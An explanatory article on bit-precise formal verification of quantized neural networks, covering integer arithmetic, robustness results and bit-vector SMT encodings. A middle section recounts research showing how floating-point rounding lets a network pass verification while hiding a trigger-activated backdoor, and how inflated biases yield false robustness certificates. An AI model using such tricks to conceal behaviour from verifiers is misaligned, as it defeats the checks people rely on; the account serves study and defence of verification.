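# Bit-precise formal verification of quantized neural networks

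## What is a quantized neural network, and what does it mean to verify one?

A quantized neural network computes with integers of few bits, usually eight, instead of the 32-bit floating-point numbers used in training. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) report in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that going from 32 bits to 8 reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. These savings make quantization useful on phones, drones and cars. However, every layer of a quantized network rounds its results and replaces any that fall outside the integer range with the nearest value in that range.

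Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it has some property for every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs tried. Most work on verifying networks analyzes an idealized network that computes with real numbers. Bit-precise verification analyzes the integer arithmetic that the deployed network performs, including rounding and the clipping of out-of-range values.

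### From real numbers to integers

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias: w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. An activation function then transforms the sum. The most common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training fixes the weights and biases, so afterwards only the inputs vary. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

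The simplest way to do this with integers is to use fixed-point numbers, which are integers read as multiples of a fixed fraction. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1.2345 with two bits after the binary point. The fraction is then 1/4, so 1.2345 is stored as the integer 5, which stands for 1.25. A signed 8-bit number with six fractional bits runs from −2 to just under 2 in steps of 1/64.

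Deployed networks often use a more flexible mapping. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes this mapping, and Google's TensorFlow Lite adopted it. A stored integer q stands for the real value s(q − z), where the scale s is the size of one step and the zero point z is the integer that stands for zero. With s = 0.01 and z = 50, the integers from 0 to 255 cover the range from −0.50 to 2.05, and the integer 130 means 0.80. The mapping represents zero exactly because networks often pad the borders of an image with zeros, and an error there would enter many sums. Fixed-point numbers are the special case where z = 0 and s is a power of two.

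Choosing the scale means trading rounding accuracy against range. Rounding moves a value within the range by at most half a step, so smaller steps make rounding more accurate. But 256 small steps cover only a short range, and any value outside it is moved to the nearest end, however far away that is.

### The four steps of a quantized neuron

For example, a neuron with inputs 0.80 and 0.30, weights 0.70 and −0.45, and bias 0.10 computes 0.560 − 0.135 + 0.100 = 0.525 over the real numbers, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The integer version here uses zero points of 0, a scale of 1/128 for the inputs, and a scale of 1/64 for the weights and the output. The bias is stored as a wider integer, and its scale is the product of the input and weight scales, 1/8192.

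| Quantity | Real value | Stored integer |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.80 | 102 |
| Second input | 0.30 | 38 |
| First weight | 0.70 | 45 |
| Second weight | −0.45 | −29 |
| Bias | 0.10 | 819 |

The first step is an integer multiply-add, 45 × 102 − 29 × 38 + 819 = 4307. A wide register called the accumulator holds this sum exactly, so the only errors so far come from rounding the five numbers in the table. One unit of the accumulator stands for 1/8192, so the sum represents about 0.5258. The second step divides the sum by 128 to convert it to the coarser scale of the output, which gives 33.65. The third step rounds this to 34. The fourth step clips the result to the range from 0 to 255, which leaves it unchanged. The output therefore represents 34/64 = 0.53125, compared with 0.525 from the real-valued neuron. Rescaling, rounding and clipping are together called requantization.

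Clipping applies the ReLU and also caps large outputs. If the bias were −0.60, the rescaled sum would be about −11, and clipping would raise it to 0, as the ReLU does. Nagel and colleagues note that hardware can model the ReLU by setting the smallest representable output to zero. If the bias were 4, the rescaled and rounded sum would be 283. Clipping would lower it to 255, and the neuron would output 3.98 where the real-valued one outputs 4.425.

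The next layer takes these altered values as its inputs, so errors carry forward through the network. Zhang and colleagues work through a small example with one hidden layer. The real-valued network outputs 0.499 and 0.640, while the quantized network outputs the integers 8 and 10, which represent 0.5 and 0.625. The second output is still larger, so the predicted class stays the same.

Variants of this scheme do not always give exactly the same result. The factor that scales down the accumulator is rarely as simple as 1/128, so Jacob and colleagues store it as an integer multiplier and a bit shift, which avoids floating-point operations. They add the bias before rescaling, as in the example. The encoding in *Neural Model Checking* (2024) shifts the sum of products first, which drops the fraction, and then adds the bias. In that order the neuron above yields 27 + 6 = 33 instead of 34. The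 rounding rule can also change the result. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes rounding to the nearest value in its text but uses a floor in its formula, and a floor would also turn 33.65 into 33. A difference of one unit is harmless for most engineering purposes, but a bit-precise proof for one variant may not hold for another.

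Where the network rounds also matters. Many image networks contain batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's outputs with constants learned in training. Before deployment, engineers usually fold those constants into the weights of the neighbouring layer, which removes the step and the rounding that would have happened there. An averaging layer adds a rounding step, because the average of several integers may not be an integer.

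### Why the accumulator is wider than its inputs

Multiplying two B-bit numbers gives a result of up to 2B bits, and adding up k such products takes about log₂ k more bits. For a layer that reads a 28 × 28 image, k is 784 and log₂ k is about 9.6, so 8-bit numbers need about 16 + 9.6 bits, or 26 after rounding up. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) derives a lower bound on the accumulator's width that also gives 26 bits for unsigned inputs and signed weights. In the worst case, the sum's magnitude is 784 × 255 × 128, or about 25.6 million. This lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, so it needs 25 bits, plus one for the sign. Henzinger and colleagues use a formula that gives 27 bits.

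The accumulator usually has 32 bits, enough for some 65,000 worst-case products. A narrower register saves energy and chip area but may overflow. In the usual binary representation of signed integers, an overflowing sum wraps around, so in an 8-bit register 127 + 1 becomes −128. Some designs instead hold the sum at the largest representable value. The result then depends on the order of the additions. For example, in an 8-bit register 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, because the first addition stops at 127, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100.

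The bound from the number types alone is often larger than necessary. Since the weights are fixed after training, Colbert and colleagues also derive a tighter bound from the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the neuron above, that sum is 74, so its products can never add up to more than 74 × 255 = 18,870 in magnitude, which fits in a signed 16-bit register.

### Two ways of obtaining the integers

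Post-training quantization converts a finished network with little or no data and no full retraining. According to Nagel and colleagues, this is mostly enough to reach 8 bits with close to the original accuracy. Jacob and colleagues found that it made small models much less accurate, and they give two common causes. Some output channels of a layer may have weights more than a hundred times larger than others, so a shared scale is far too coarse for the small ones. A few outlying weights can also stretch the range, which makes all the other weights less precise.

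Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training process. The forward computation rounds values as the quantized network would, while the training program keeps the weights in floating point so that it can adjust them by small amounts. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so the program treats the slope as 1 when it computes the adjustments. This method takes more effort than post-training quantization but generally gives better accuracy at low bit widths.

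How the weights were obtained makes no difference to verification. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) points out that the problem concerns the safety of the resulting quantized network, whatever its relation to the original. Quantization-aware training only simulates integer arithmetic, usually with floating-point operations on general-purpose hardware, so the object to verify is the integer program that runs on the device.

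### A network under an interpretation

The function a neural network computes depends on its arithmetic as well as its weights and layers. Henzinger and colleagues call each choice of arithmetic an interpretation of the network f, and write it as a subscript on ⟦f⟧: ℝ for the idealized network over the real numbers, float32 for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and int-k for k-bit fixed-point arithmetic. The example neuron outputs 0.525 over the real numbers and 0.53125 in its 8-bit version, so the statement "on this input the output is at most 0.53" is true only of the real-valued version. *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that such disagreements also affect robustness, which the next section discusses.

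Even "8-bit arithmetic" does not specify a single interpretation. Alsmann and colleagues define a fixed-point arithmetic by its set of representable numbers, a rounding rule and an overflow rule, and apply both rules after every multiplication and addition. In Jacob and colleagues' scheme, the accumulator holds the exact sum, which is rounded once at the end. Two networks with identical 8-bit weights can therefore compute different functions.

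### The verification problem

Once the interpretation is fixed, the verification problem takes two conditions: A, on the inputs, and B, on the outputs. The task is to decide whether

for every input x: if A(x) holds and y = ⟦f⟧(x), then B(y) holds.

Equivalently, no input satisfies A while its output violates B. Most tools use this form and search for a counterexample, which is an x such that A(x) holds, y = ⟦f⟧(x), and B(y) fails. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. If none exists, the property holds.

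Researchers most often verify local robustness, which requires that no input within a given distance of a sample changes the predicted class. Let x* be the sample, c its class and ε the attack radius. Condition A requires |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i of the input, and condition B requires output c to be the largest. An input that satisfies A and violates B is an adversarial example. Because each output of a quantized network has only a few hundred possible values, outputs can tie, so the property must include a rule for ties. Zhang and colleagues choose the first of the tied classes. Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one sample, and it doesn't establish that c is the correct class for that sample unless c comes from a human label.

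For a quantized network, the attack radius is a whole number of steps and the set of inputs is finite, so one could in principle run the network on all of them. But even with a radius of one step, each pixel in a 784-pixel image can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images to try, or roughly 10³⁷⁴.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that answers such questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it answers "true" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness matters more for safety, and it is easy to lose. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) require only that a complete verifier confirm every true property. They observe that a search for adversarial examples meets this definition if it answers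 "true" whenever it finds none, though it would also confirm many false properties. They also stress that soundness depends on how the network is interpreted, so a verifier may be sound for the network over the real numbers but unsound for the one that runs.

Verification relies on a few kinds of solver. A SAT solver looks for truth values that make a purely Boolean formula true, or shows that there are none. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers or machine words. An ILP solver looks for integers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Given an exact encoding of the network and enough time, each can determine whether the property being verified holds.

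Bound propagation takes less computation. It computes, layer by layer, an interval or other simple region that contains every value a neuron can take. Suppose each stored input of the example neuron can change by at most one step, so that the first lies between 101 and 103 and the second between 37 and 39. The accumulator then lies between 4233 and 4381, and after requantization the output is 33 or 34. If the property is that the output never exceeds 40, this proves it without searching through the nine possible inputs. Over several layers, the intervals tend to grow too wide because they allow combinations of values that no single input produces. The method remains sound, but it may return "unknown" for a true property.

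## Why can a property proved over real numbers fail in the network that runs?

Rounding can move a neuron's output across the boundary between two classes, and the direction of the move can change from one precision to the next. *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* demonstrates this with a network small enough to work through by hand. One neuron multiplies the input by 1/2, the next subtracts the result from 1, and a third multiplies what remains by 3/2. The quantized versions use fixed-point numbers with one, two or three fractional bits, and after each multiplication they drop whatever does not fit. An input of 3/2 gives these values:

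| Arithmetic | After multiplying by 1/2 | After subtracting from 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Three fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Two fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One fractional bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With three fractional bits nothing is lost, because every value in the calculation is a multiple of 1/8. With two bits, the final 3/8 drops to 1/4. With one bit, the first product already drops from 3/4 to 1/2, and because the next neuron subtracts it, the output rises above its exact value. Rounding to the nearest value can also make a result too low or too high, depending on the number of bits. For example, 5/16 becomes 3/8 with three fractional bits, 1/4 with two and 1/2 with one.

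Giacobbe and colleagues turn this into a classifier by adding a second branch that computes a rival output. A fixed threshold shows the effect with less arithmetic. Suppose the network predicts class A when the output exceeds 1/4 and class B otherwise. All four versions then assign input 1 to class A and input 2 to class B. In every version the output never rises as the input grows, so only the ends of an interval need checking.

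For the sample 1 with an attack radius of 1/2, the input most likely to change class is 3/2. Over the real numbers its output is 3/8, so the network is robust. It is also robust with one or three fractional bits, but with two the output is 1/4 and the prediction changes to B. Verifying only the real-valued network would therefore miss an attack on the network deployed with two fractional bits.

The opposite error occurs at the sample 2 with the same radius. Over the real numbers, the input 3/2 changes the prediction from B to A, but the two-bit network predicts B throughout the range, so the real-valued result is a false alarm. If the radius grows to 1, both networks are vulnerable because both classify the input 1 as A. A verifier for the real-valued network might still return 3/2 as its counterexample, which does not transfer to the two-bit network.

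Robustness is thus non-monotonic in the number of bits, so a network can be robust at one precision, vulnerable at the next and robust again at the one after. A proof of robustness at 8 bits does not establish robustness at 6 bits, and proofs at both precisions would not establish it at 7 bits.

### How often the conclusions differ in a trained network

Giacobbe and colleagues measured these errors on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Their classifier has 890 neurons: 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32, and 10 outputs. They trained it in floating point and then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, leaving the input pixels at their original 8 bits. They checked local robustness on the first 300 test images, with an attack radius of 1 for the first 200 and 2 for the rest. They verified the real-valued network with Reluplex, a complete verifier, and the quantized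 ones with their own bit-precise verifier, which the next section describes. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, so 244 have results at every precision.

| Network | Missed attacks | False alarms | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 bits | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 bits | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
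| 10 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Original | – | – | 94.7% | 91.4% |

At 6 bits, real-valued verification missed vulnerabilities in 61 of 244 images (25%). At 10 bits, it missed a vulnerability in one image and wrongly reported one in another.

The 25.0% figure appears to reflect mostly lost accuracy. The 6-bit network misclassifies 65 of the 244 images without any attack, and 74 images count as not robust. The paper's formal definition compares a prediction only with the network's own prediction for the unperturbed image, so a misclassified image could still count as robust. However, robust accuracy stays 3 to 5 points below ordinary accuracy at every precision, which suggests that misclassified images count as not robust. If so, only 9 images are both correctly classified and open to attack at 6 bits, compared with 8 for the original network, and at least 52 of the 61 missed vulnerabilities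 are images that the 6-bit network misclassifies without any attack.

These are still failures of the real-valued proof, which guaranteed the right class throughout a neighbourhood when the deployed network gets even the centre wrong. But an ordinary accuracy test would easily expose them. The 7-bit result is more worrying because accuracy is only 2.9 points below the original, yet real-valued verification missed vulnerability in 6.6% of the images. On some images, the 7-bit network was robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks were not, so non-monotonicity occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

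Some attacks on the real-valued network also failed to transfer to the quantized versions. Among images where both networks were vulnerable, 8% of the attacks found for the real-valued network did not work on the 6-bit version, and 20% did not work on the 10-bit version. Giacobbe and colleagues take this to mean that attacks on higher-precision networks must be targeted more precisely. The counts are too small to support much of a trend, at about 1 attack in 13 for 6 bits and 4 in 20 for 10 bits.

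Attacking the quantized network directly takes less computation than verifying it, but can also miss vulnerabilities. The same experiment tested a gradient-based attack, which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong class. The attack succeeded on every vulnerable image at 10 bits, but at 7 bits it failed on about 4 of the 33 vulnerable images.

Papers disagree over whether fewer bits generally make a network less robust. *QEBVerif* (2022), which presents a tool for bounding quantization error, suggests that they do because coarse rounding can magnify a small perturbation in the hidden neurons, but this is speculation based on 30 verification tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, among MNIST networks with 100 hidden neurons and weights of 1 to 10 bits, those with fewer bits tended to resist attack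 better, and those with one-bit weights did best. But that experiment used a single-step gradient attack, and a network that resists such an attack may still be vulnerable to others. Gradient attacks can also miss more adversarial examples on low-bit networks, so part of the apparent advantage may come from the weakness of the test.

### A fairness property

Precision also affects properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network on data from 1,000 students to predict mathematics scores from 0 to 100. The inputs were gender, parents' education, lunch plan and whether the student had taken a preparation course. The researchers then looked for the largest gap between the predictions for two students who differed only in gender. They raised the permitted gap step by step until their verifier proved that no pair of students exceeded it.

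The largest gap was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at 9 and 10. Over the same range, the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points and was lowest at 7 bits, so the usual measure of quality did not reflect the growth in the gap.

The result covers the worst case over all combinations of features, including combinations that may describe no actual student. In the data itself, male students scored about 5 points higher on average. The worst-case gap widened steadily as bits were removed, unlike robustness in the small example above. However, one predictor on one dataset is not enough to establish that quantization generally increases bias.

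### Why the order of a floating-point sum matters

The original MNIST network ran in floating-point arithmetic, so it did not compute over the real numbers either. Floating-point arithmetic also rounds, though far more finely. A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Because the number of digits is fixed, neighbouring numbers are close together near zero and far apart when they are large. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and the 64-bit format, float64, keeps 53.

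Alsmann and colleagues point out that fixed-point addition works bit by bit, and each bit of the result depends only on the bits in the same position and a carry. Before adding two numbers, floating-point hardware must shift the smaller one until both have the same exponent. The digits that no longer fit are lost to rounding.

Because each sum is rounded, the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example in float64, where 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

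Integer addition does not round, so if the accumulator is wide enough to avoid overflow, adding the terms in any order gives the same total. A quantized network that rounds only after completing the sum therefore gives the same output regardless of the order. A verifier can also rearrange a neuron's sum into whatever form is easiest to analyze.

The program that describes a floating-point network often doesn't specify the order of additions. A library may use different methods on different processors, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, whose partial results may arrive in a different order each time. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that this alone can change the predicted class for the same input. The effect is strongest for inputs near a decision boundary. According to the same paper, standard robustness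 tests that ignore these machine-level details may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%.

### False proofs about floating-point networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a systematic search for cases where a verifier reports robustness but the running network has an adversarial example. The search used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a commercial solver that works in float64. The networks were small image classifiers with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, to resist adversarial attacks.

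The search starts with an ordinary test image and darkens it until MIPVerify only just reports that the network is robust. Darkening the image further by less than one part in ten million would reverse the result. The verifier then helps find the image, within the attack radius of the darkened one, on which the correct class has the smallest lead over the other classes. This lead is so small that rounding errors can exceed it. Finally, the program randomly changes patches of pixels by up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, staying within the attack radius, until the network's rounding errors combine to change the predicted class.

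Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each dataset and on five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases, including some for each of the five implementations. The most vulnerable implementation, which accounted for 32 of the 82, uses an algorithm that computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors. The search deliberately placed each image at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so the ratio of 82 to 320 does not estimate how often proofs fail on ordinary images.

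Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999, provides no guarantee, because nobody has shown that the errors stay within the margin and some networks magnify them greatly. They found that an incomplete verifier, CROWN, was harder to exploit because its looser bounds leave some room for these errors. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, they could still make CROWN wrongly report robustness by choosing the network's weights as well.

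Zombori and colleagues designed a network in which this discrepancy can be made arbitrarily large. Its key neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the solver adds the 1 to ω first, rounding removes it and the result is 0. The neuron then acts as a switch that is on in the deployed network and off in the verifier's calculation. The researchers tested 8,500 parameter combinations with three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

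Such a switch can hide a backdoor. In the researchers' demonstration on MNIST, the trigger was a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05, whereas that pixel is 0 in every image in the dataset. The modified network passes verification as the original does, but its maker can use the trigger to produce any behaviour they choose. A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, so the researchers also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of moderate weights, and the attack still worked in nearly all cases. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack because it upsets the exact cancellation, but the researchers conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

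That attack relies on errors in the solver's arithmetic, so more careful arithmetic would prevent it. Szász and colleagues exploited the gap between the real-valued network and the deployed one, which remains even if the verifier's calculations contain no numerical errors. They planted backdoors that respond to the computing environment, such as the order of summation or the precision.

### When the errors are too small to matter

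These examples all involve an image prepared for the purpose or a network built to deceive. One could reasonably expect real-valued proofs to hold almost always for an ordinary network running at high precision on ordinary inputs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests this expectation most directly.

Murray studied a method that relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast a network's outputs can change. If the predicted class leads every other class by more than L times the attack radius, no input within that radius can change the prediction. The constant usually overestimates the change, which gives the method a safety margin, but it was not known whether this margin absorbs rounding errors. He used a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, so any false result had to come from rounding in the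 network itself.

Murray found false certificates for three float32 image classifiers, collecting 30 counterexamples for each at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii were smaller at higher precision, falling from around 10⁻³ with 16-bit floating point to below 10⁻¹⁴ with float64. At the radii normally used for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

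A search that finds nothing proves little by itself, so Murray also developed a certifier that allows for the worst possible rounding error, whatever the order of the sums. On MNIST, the original method certified 95.74% of the test images and the new one 95.50%, so almost all of these images have a proof that covers float32 execution. The reply is sound when rounding errors are small compared with the lead of the predicted class and the slack in the method, but a real-valued verifier cannot check that condition.

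Murray showed how easily the condition can fail. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then cancelled its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing over the real numbers, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But in float32, the large intermediate values increase the rounding error about a millionfold. The real-valued certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, but the search found adversarial examples for 24 of them. The same modification to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. The reply therefore depends on trusting whoever supplied the weights.

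The effect of rounding also depends on precision. In float64, every image certified over the real numbers remained certified when rounding was taken into account. In float32, the loss was small for most models, but on CIFAR-10 the share of certified images fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. Using measurements from a more precise run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. In 16-bit floating point, the method certified no images. The worst-case relative error of a sum grows roughly with its number of terms. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network, the estimate at this precision is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the quantities involved.

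The MNIST results of Giacobbe and colleagues fit the same pattern, with real-valued verification wrong on 2 of 244 images at 10 bits and on 69 at 6 bits. A network with so few bits rounds even more coarsely than 16-bit floating point, so a general worst-case allowance for rounding would often make it impossible to prove anything. A later section covers tighter bounds specific to the network and its inputs.

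Another way is to model every rounding operation exactly. This is possible for floating point, but current tools struggle with it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. In their basic configurations, CBMC gave the correct answer on 371 tasks but wrongly reported a violation on another 121, while ESBMC gave no wrong answers but reached a verdict on only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. The largest network in this benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, according to Murray. Most specialized neural-network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume real arithmetic.

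Quantized networks are in one respect easier to model exactly, because their rounding, though coarse, follows a fixed rule and the order of summation does not affect the result. Jia and Rinard therefore propose quantization as a remedy, and their argument applies even if the hardware computes in floating point. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the implementation's error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value. The verifier can then compute the same numbers as the network, provided it reproduces the same quantized operations.

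## How is a quantized network checked with bit-vector formulas?

A bit-vector formula can reproduce the operations of a quantized network exactly. Its variables are fixed-width machine words, and its operators are processor operations such as addition, multiplication, shifts and comparisons. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced this approach for networks with many-bit numbers in *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?* and describe it as the first complete method for such networks. They write the network and the property being checked as one formula and pass it to an SMT solver.

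### One neuron as a formula

The encoding uses three bit-vectors for each neuron. The first holds the weighted sum of the inputs. The second holds the result of shifting this sum right, to convert it to the output's scale, and then adding the bias. The third holds the output after clipping.

The example neuron from the first section has the stored weights 45 and −29, and dividing its sum by 128 amounts to a right shift of seven places. This encoding adds the bias after the shift, as 6 units of the output. Suppose again that each input can move one step from 102 and 38, and that the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 40. The complete formula joins five constraints with "and":

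| Constraint | Role |
|---|---|
| 101 ≤ x₁ ≤ 103 and 37 ≤ x₂ ≤ 39 | Permitted inputs |
| s = 45x₁ − 29x₂ | Weighted sum |
| t = 6 + ashr(s, 7) | Shifted sum plus bias |
| y = ite(t < 0, 0, ite(t ≥ 255, 255, t)) | Clipped output |
| y > 40 | Negated property |

The operator ashr (arithmetic right shift) moves every bit of the word to the right, drops the bits that no longer fit, and fills the empty places on the left with copies of the sign bit, so a negative number stays negative. The operator ite ("if-then-else") returns its second argument if the first is true and its third otherwise.

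The last constraint negates the property, so any values that make the whole formula true are a counterexample. Here the sum s lies between 3414 and 3562, so y is 32 or 33 and no counterexample exists. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. If the property were that the output never exceeds 32, the last constraint would be y > 32. The solver could then return x₁ = 102 and x₂ = 38, which give s = 3488 and y = 33.

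The output words of each layer are the input words of the next. For local robustness, the negated property requires some other class to have a larger output than the original class, so a tie counts as robust. The formula can also contain several copies of a network. In the experiment on students' grades, Giacobbe and colleagues encoded the same network twice, once for each student in a pair.

The encoding gives its words the worst-case accumulator width from the first section, which is 17 bits for the example neuron.

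### From words to Boolean clauses

Boolector, the SMT solver that performed best in these experiments, first runs fast search methods. If these find no answer, it uses bit-blasting, which replaces each 17-bit word with 17 Boolean variables and each operation with a circuit of logic gates.

The circuit adds two numbers as one would on paper, combining two bits and a carry at each position. The result bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. A SAT solver needs these rules as clauses, each of which requires at least one of a few variables to have a given value. The rule for the result bit takes eight clauses and the rule for the carry takes six, so adding two 17-bit words takes up to 238 clauses.

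Multiplying by a fixed weight amounts to adding shifted copies of the input. Since 45 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 1, the product 45x₁ is the sum of four copies of x₁, shifted left by five, three, two and zero places. The weight 29 = 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 also needs four copies. Each product takes three additions, so with the final subtraction the weighted sum takes seven operations, or up to 1,666 clauses. The right shift needs no clauses, because it only changes which bit of s feeds which bit of the result. Each if-then-else becomes a switch at every bit position.

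The SAT solver then sets one variable, works out which other values follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It also adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible, so that it doesn't try it again. In the example, only the last two bits of each input are open, because the binary forms of 101, 102 and 103 all begin with 11001, and those of 37, 38 and 39 with 1001. Every setting of these four bits either breaks the input constraint or makes y too small.

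An image classifier is much harder to check. In the MNIST network of the previous section, each of the 64 neurons in the first hidden layer adds up 784 products. At 8 bits, these additions alone produce roughly 18 million clauses before any simplification. It therefore helps to keep the formula at the word level for as long as possible. *QNNVerifier* (2021), which presents a tool for verifying networks with SMT solvers, cites compactness as the advantage of SMT formulas over Boolean ones.

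### Rounding negative sums

The text and the formula in Giacobbe and colleagues' paper differ in how they round the scaled sum. According to the text, scaling removes the fractional part, which means rounding toward zero. The formula uses an arithmetic right shift, which always rounds down. The results are the same for positive sums but can differ by one unit for negative sums.

If a neuron's sum is −3 and the shift is one place, the exact result is −3/2. Rounding toward zero gives −1. As a four-bit word, −3 is 1101, and shifting it right while repeating the sign bit gives 1110, which is −2. With a bias of 2, the neuron outputs 1 if it rounds toward zero and 0 if it shifts the bits. With a bias of 1 or less, clipping makes the output 0 in both cases.

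According to the paper, the scaling is in practice an arithmetic shift, so the formula probably matches the hardware and the paper's wording is imprecise. But software may use either division or a shift, and the results can differ. In C, −3 / 2 gives −1, while −3 >> 1 gives −2 with the usual compilers. A proof that models the scaling as a shift is therefore bit-precise only for programs that implement it as a shift.

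### The order of summation

A processor usually computes a weighted sum by adding one product at a time to the accumulator. A formula that does the same contains a long chain, ((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃) + …, and in a neuron with 784 inputs the first product passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, split each half again, and continue until single products remain, which does not change the value of an integer sum. This balanced layout also has 783 additions, but no product passes through more than ten of them.

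It does affect the solver. These are Boolector's median times for checking the robustness of one MNIST image, with a limit of 16 hours:

| Layout | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 h 25 min | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| Balanced | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

The reported speed-up is empirical, and no derivation is given. A likely reason is that a decision about one bit reaches the output in fewer steps when the circuit is shallower.

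They also say that the time roughly doubles with each added bit. The median time grows unevenly, almost fivefold from 6 to 7 bits but only by about half from 8 to 9. Over the whole range, it grows by an average factor of 2.3 per bit.

Three other solvers failed on the 6-bit network with either layout. Z3 and Yices2 exceeded the 16-hour limit, and CVC4 ran out of memory. The researchers then tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, which classified 98.56% of test images correctly. At 6 bits, Boolector proved robustness for 99% of the images they tested, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. From 7 bits upward, it timed out on every image.

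### Simplifying the formula in advance

Much of the bit-vector formula for a quantized network describes cases that cannot occur. Henzinger and colleagues use bound propagation to compute an interval for every neuron, then use these intervals to shorten the formula before the solver starts. They chose plain intervals over more complex shapes because clipping neuron values at an upper limit makes linear approximations less effective and keeps the intervals from growing without limit.

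Their most effective technique removes dead branches, the parts of an if-then-else that no permitted input can reach. If the interval for t lies entirely at or below zero, the output is the constant 0. If it lies entirely at or above the upper limit, the output is that limit. If it lies between zero and the upper limit, the output is t. In the example neuron, t is always 32 or 33, so both comparisons are removed. When the interval crosses only one of the limits, one comparison remains.

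The published rule for the middle case swaps the lower and upper bounds, which looks like a misprint. Taken literally, it would remove the clipping from a neuron whose values run from −5 to 10, so the formula would describe a different network.

The intervals also determine how wide each word needs to be. A signed word for values between lb and ub needs 1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1) bits, rounded up. The example sum never exceeds 3562, so 13 bits are enough instead of 17. Every addition that contributes to the sum then uses fewer bits.

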